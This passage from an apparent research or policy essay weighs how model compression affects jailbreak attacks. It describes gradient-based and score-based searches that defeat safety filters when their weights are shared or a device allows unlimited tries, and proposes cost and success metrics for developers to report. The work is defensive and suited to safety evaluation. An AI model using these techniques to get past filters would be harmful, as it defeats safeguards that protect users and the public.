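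A developer might publish an open model together with the filter that also protects its paid service. Anyone could then use the filter's weights to search for inputs it misses. For text filters, this search costs only cents at any of the usual sizes, so the decision to share the filter matters far more than the filter's size. If the paid service used a separate private filter, attackers could not compute that filter's gradients directly, though they could still try to imitate it.

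Of the cases here, only with images might the generator's speed limit the attacker, because a search can run through the generator and the filter together. That search works only if the service accepts tuned noise and the attacker has the generator or a close surrogate. The generator's speed doesn't matter if the attacker only wants to upload a harmful image to a site that uses the filter, because the attacker can make the image first and then alter its pixels using gradients through the filter alone.

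Some products store a compressed model on a phone and try to prevent the owner from reading the weights. While that protection holds, an attacker has no gradients. Anyone who breaks it can publish the weights, and everyone else can then search for attacks with the usual small amount of compute. Extracting the weights is the hard part, and it takes skilled work that compression doesn't make easier.

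Compression can help an attacker even if they can't break the lock. A host can suspend an account that keeps sending blocked prompts, but a phone that works offline may let the attacker try thousands. If each call takes one second and the phone reveals the filter's score, a score-based search with 300 calls, like the one against the repaired guard model, takes five minutes. A model that runs ten times faster cuts this to 30 seconds. The attack's speed would then depend on forward passes rather than gradients, and the developer could respond by hiding the scores and limiting the number of tries on the device.

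If the developer offers a model only through an interface and no close relative exists, nobody outside can compute the gradient. Distilling or quantizing the model then affects attackers only by changing its behavior and making queries cheaper or faster, and the main limit on an attack is the number of tries. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about hacking, estimating that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level security challenges. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

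The compute needed for gradients is therefore rarely the main limit in these situations. It comes closest to being the main limit for someone who attacks image services in bulk, can't remove their safeguards and needs a new search for each picture, though GPU memory can also limit that attacker. For most other releases, a developer has more reason to worry about weaker safeguards and shared weaknesses than about how much compute a search takes.

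### What a developer could report

Developers could settle much of this question by running the same attacks on the teacher and student models and publishing the cost of each. The table lists measurements that would separate the effects of compression from those of everything else an attacker can do.

| Measurement | What it would tell the developer |
|---|---|
| Success with plain requests and known templates | Whether an attacker needs to search at all |
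| Compute to 50 percent success by gradient-based search, filter off | How much work the safety training adds |
| The same search with the filter on | How much more work the filter adds |
| Success after spending $1 and $100 per request | What a small or a patient attacker can afford |
| Cost of fine-tuning until refusals nearly stop | Whether search matters to someone with the weights |
| Share of the student's attacks that work on the teacher | Whether the release exposes a closed product |

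When the filter is on, the attack search has to target both the model and the filter. Otherwise, the result may show only that the filter blocks attacks that weren't designed to get past it. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a study in which attacks tailored to 12 recent defenses succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, although the original tests had reported that the defenses almost never failed.

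Developers should also separate a student that is only faster from one that is easier to attack. Let $C$ be the computation to 50 percent success and $c$ the computation per search step, for the teacher $T$ and the student $S$. Then

$$\frac{C_T}{C_S} = \frac{c_T}{c_S}\times r,$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the numbers of steps. Suppose each step takes 14 times as much computation on the teacher. If the whole attack also takes 14 times as much, then $r=1$ and the student resists the search as well as the teacher does. If the attack takes 28 times as much, then $r=2$, and the student gives way in half as many steps. More safety training could fix the second problem, whereas the first is an unavoidable result of making the model faster.

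A 50 percent success rate is a convenient standard but a poor one for the worst harms. If one success in a hundred would be serious, developers should report the computation needed to reach 1 percent. They should also report categories of harm separately, because the computation an attack needs can differ about fivefold between them. Publishing the full curve of success against computation would let readers choose their own threshold.

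The curve also helps when an attack never reaches 50 percent success. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarize it as average efficiency, the success gained per unit of computation. For attacks that do reach 50 percent, average efficiency is usually close to 0.5 divided by the computation they needed, so it adds little. But on the Tulu 3 model after its first stage of training, PAIR was seven times as efficient as GCG, although neither reached 50 percent within ten steps, and listing both as "not reached" would have hidden that difference.

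These tests would cost little compared with training. At the earlier prices, 500-step searches on 200 requests would cost $40 on an 8-billion-parameter language model and $5 on a student one-eighth its size. For the image generators, 200 searches of 100 rounds each would cost about $400 on the teacher and $30 on the student. Running the image tests ten times would cost $4,300, or $43,000 if the code ran ten times slower than assumed. At the same hourly price, the GPU time for training gpt-oss-120b would cost about $5.8 million.

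The developer can publish the costs and success rates without the prompts that worked. A better search algorithm can make the numbers obsolete, so the developer should state which algorithm it used and the date, and repeat the tests when a better one appears. For models under the EU code, the details would fit naturally in the confidential report to regulators, which already has to describe the differences between versions and the limits of their safeguards.

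Developers should also decide before testing which results would change the release. METR complained that outsiders couldn't see the thresholds for gpt-oss. A developer could commit, for example, to repairing any student that can be broken in half as many attack steps as its teacher, and to delaying an open student if more than 5 percent of the attacks found on it work on the closed teacher. These numbers are illustrations, and the right ones depend on how much harm the model could do. A developer who expects the student to be hosted behind safeguards has more reason to set strict limits on $r$ than one who expects people to run it privately, where they can fine-tune the safeguards away.
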